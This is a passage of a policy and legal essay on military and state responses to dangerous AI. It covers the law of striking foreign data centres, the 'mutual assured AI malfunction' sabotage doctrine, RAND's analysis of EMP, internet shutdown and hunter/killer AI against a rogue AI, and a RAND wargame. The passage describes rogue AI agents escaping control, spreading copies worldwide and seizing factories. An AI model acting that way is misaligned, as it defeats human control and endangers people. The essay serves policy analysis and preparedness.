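The host state must also take feasible steps to keep military systems apart from civilian ones, as South Korea did by building a separate data centre for its armed forces. Moffet and Travers compare putting military systems in a civilian data centre to building a munitions factory in a residential area. A government that hid a dangerous AI among hospital records would break this rule, but the attacker would still have to take the patients into account.

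### The rights of the state where the machines stand

Although Amazon is an American company, Iran attacked the territory of the UAE and Bahrain when it bombed the company's data centres there. Just Security's lawyers have no doubt that this started an armed conflict between Iran and each of the two countries. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime would also risk starting an armed conflict with the host state. Even if the building were a military objective, the attacker would need the host's consent, the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

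The owner's permission to destroy a data centre would not replace the host state's consent. If Amazon asked the US Air Force to destroy its servers in Dubai, the UAE could still complain, just as Argentina could complain about Eichmann's abduction whether or not he had agreed to go. Asking the UAE to act would make more sense, since its police can shut down a data centre with far less damage than a missile would cause.

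### Threatening sabotage before the AI is finished

An attack on machines would achieve most before an AI is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, builds a theory of deterrence on this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power could safely let a rival build an AI far more capable than people, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage should discourage any state from racing ahead.

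Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War. A state would start by spying on its rival's project and could then sabotage it secretly, for example by having a hacker or an insider spoil the training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. The three want governments to make these steps clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also suggest building large AI data centres away from cities.

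The proposal targets training projects because they are much easier to stop than finished models. Training a very capable model takes many processors working together for weeks or months, and few sites have enough of them. Developers save partly trained versions, called checkpoints, so a strike would not make them start over, but they would need another large cluster to continue. Once training is over, the finished weights can run on far fewer machines and copies can spread. Sabotage can delay the end of training but helps little afterwards, so the proposal also calls for strict security around weights and advanced chips.

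There are several serious objections:

- A rival may not be able to tell how close a project is to success. If it waits too long, the finished weights may already be in several places, and if it acts too soon, it attacks a project that was no threat.
- Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Here a state would have to strike first, on the basis of a prediction.
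- Developers can spread training over many sites, bury them or guard them better.
- Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have answers to most of these. They think large AI projects are easy to spy on, because they employ many people and use conspicuous buildings. They would watch above all for a project that hands AI research over to AI systems, which could suddenly accelerate progress. Moving large data centres underground would take years, and rivals would probably notice and could act before it was finished. They intend the range of threats to make bombing unnecessary. They also argue that their theory "already describes the strategic picture", since states could sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone approves.

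The reply about hardening is persuasive for the largest projects, at least for now. The reply about timing is weaker, because even if spies learn how many processors a project uses, its own staff may not know in advance what the next model will be able to do. The danger of escalation also remains. Moffet and Travers report that the United States and Israel bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, which they describe as a response to Iran's strikes. Those countries were already at war, so the bombing is weak evidence on whether a single act of sabotage would start a war.

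The legal basis is also weak, because training a model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent threat of one. A government could argue that waiting would leave it defenceless, but that is an argument for preventive war, which most states reject.

### RAND's study of three global measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice once an AI has spread around the world and deterrence has therefore failed. The study assumes an extreme case in which the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep going without human help. Vermeer leaves out strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale, and examines three other measures.

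A nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can ruin electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

The strong part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. An unplugged disk in a basement would have a good chance of surviving because it isn't connected to long cables, which pick up far more of the pulse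 than short wires.

The explosions could wreck electricity grids across whole continents, along with the computers and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the measure is probably not viable, and suggests cutting their power instead if the authorities know which data centres to stop.

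**Shutting down the internet.** This could stop copies from spreading further and from coordinating with one another. It would not remove those already in place. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

1. Networks tell each other which routes to use for traffic. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.
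2. The domain name system translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Shutting them down looks more feasible, but other computers keep recent answers, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also store the numbers and do without names.
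3. Workers could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Closing the ten or twenty busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links.

A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payments, power systems and much else. Governments would then have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

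Vermeer describes two kinds of program that would spread to the machines a rogue AI was using. "Digital vermin" would use up the machines' computing power, leaving the AI less. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into machines and adapt as the rogue AI tried to stop them.

A hunter AI would have a great advantage over a rogue AI, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its compute. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might escape human control, and strict limits might make it too weak. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative.

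No test has shown that any of the three measures would remove every copy. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the United States acts alone. If most governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could disconnect infected machines on its own territory, doing much less harm than a global shutdown.

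A host state that wanted to protect the AI would spoil such a plan. An internet shutdown would not stop an AI on the host's closed network, and the host's data centres would cancel the hunter's advantage in compute. The other governments could still cut off the host's outside connections, which would limit what the AI could do abroad but leave it running.

Speed matters in every case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It also finds that developers have set no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency, so officials could lose time arguing about whether to declare one.

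### Finding out who is responsible

A government also has to know whom it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which RAND tested this. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025 with 50 people in total, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest researchers. The participants played the president's most senior national security advisers.

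In the first half, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible, and that the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess could have prevented the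 best response.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a way to capture and study copies of the AI, and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

Smith and colleagues present these as early findings. The researchers wrote the scenario, chose to emphasise loss of control and told the players the answer after a week, which a real government might not get. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. But even outside this scenario, investigators may trace an attack to a data centre without learning who controls the AI inside it.

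If the data centre is in another country, the government there might be directing the AI, might have lost control of it, or might not know that a criminal has rented the machines. Bombing would turn a government that did not know from a likely partner into an enemy, but a government that was directing the AI might use a warning to move copies of it elsewhere. The United States faced a similar choice over whether to warn Pakistan before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, but an attacker would gain much less from surprise if the AI already had backups elsewhere.
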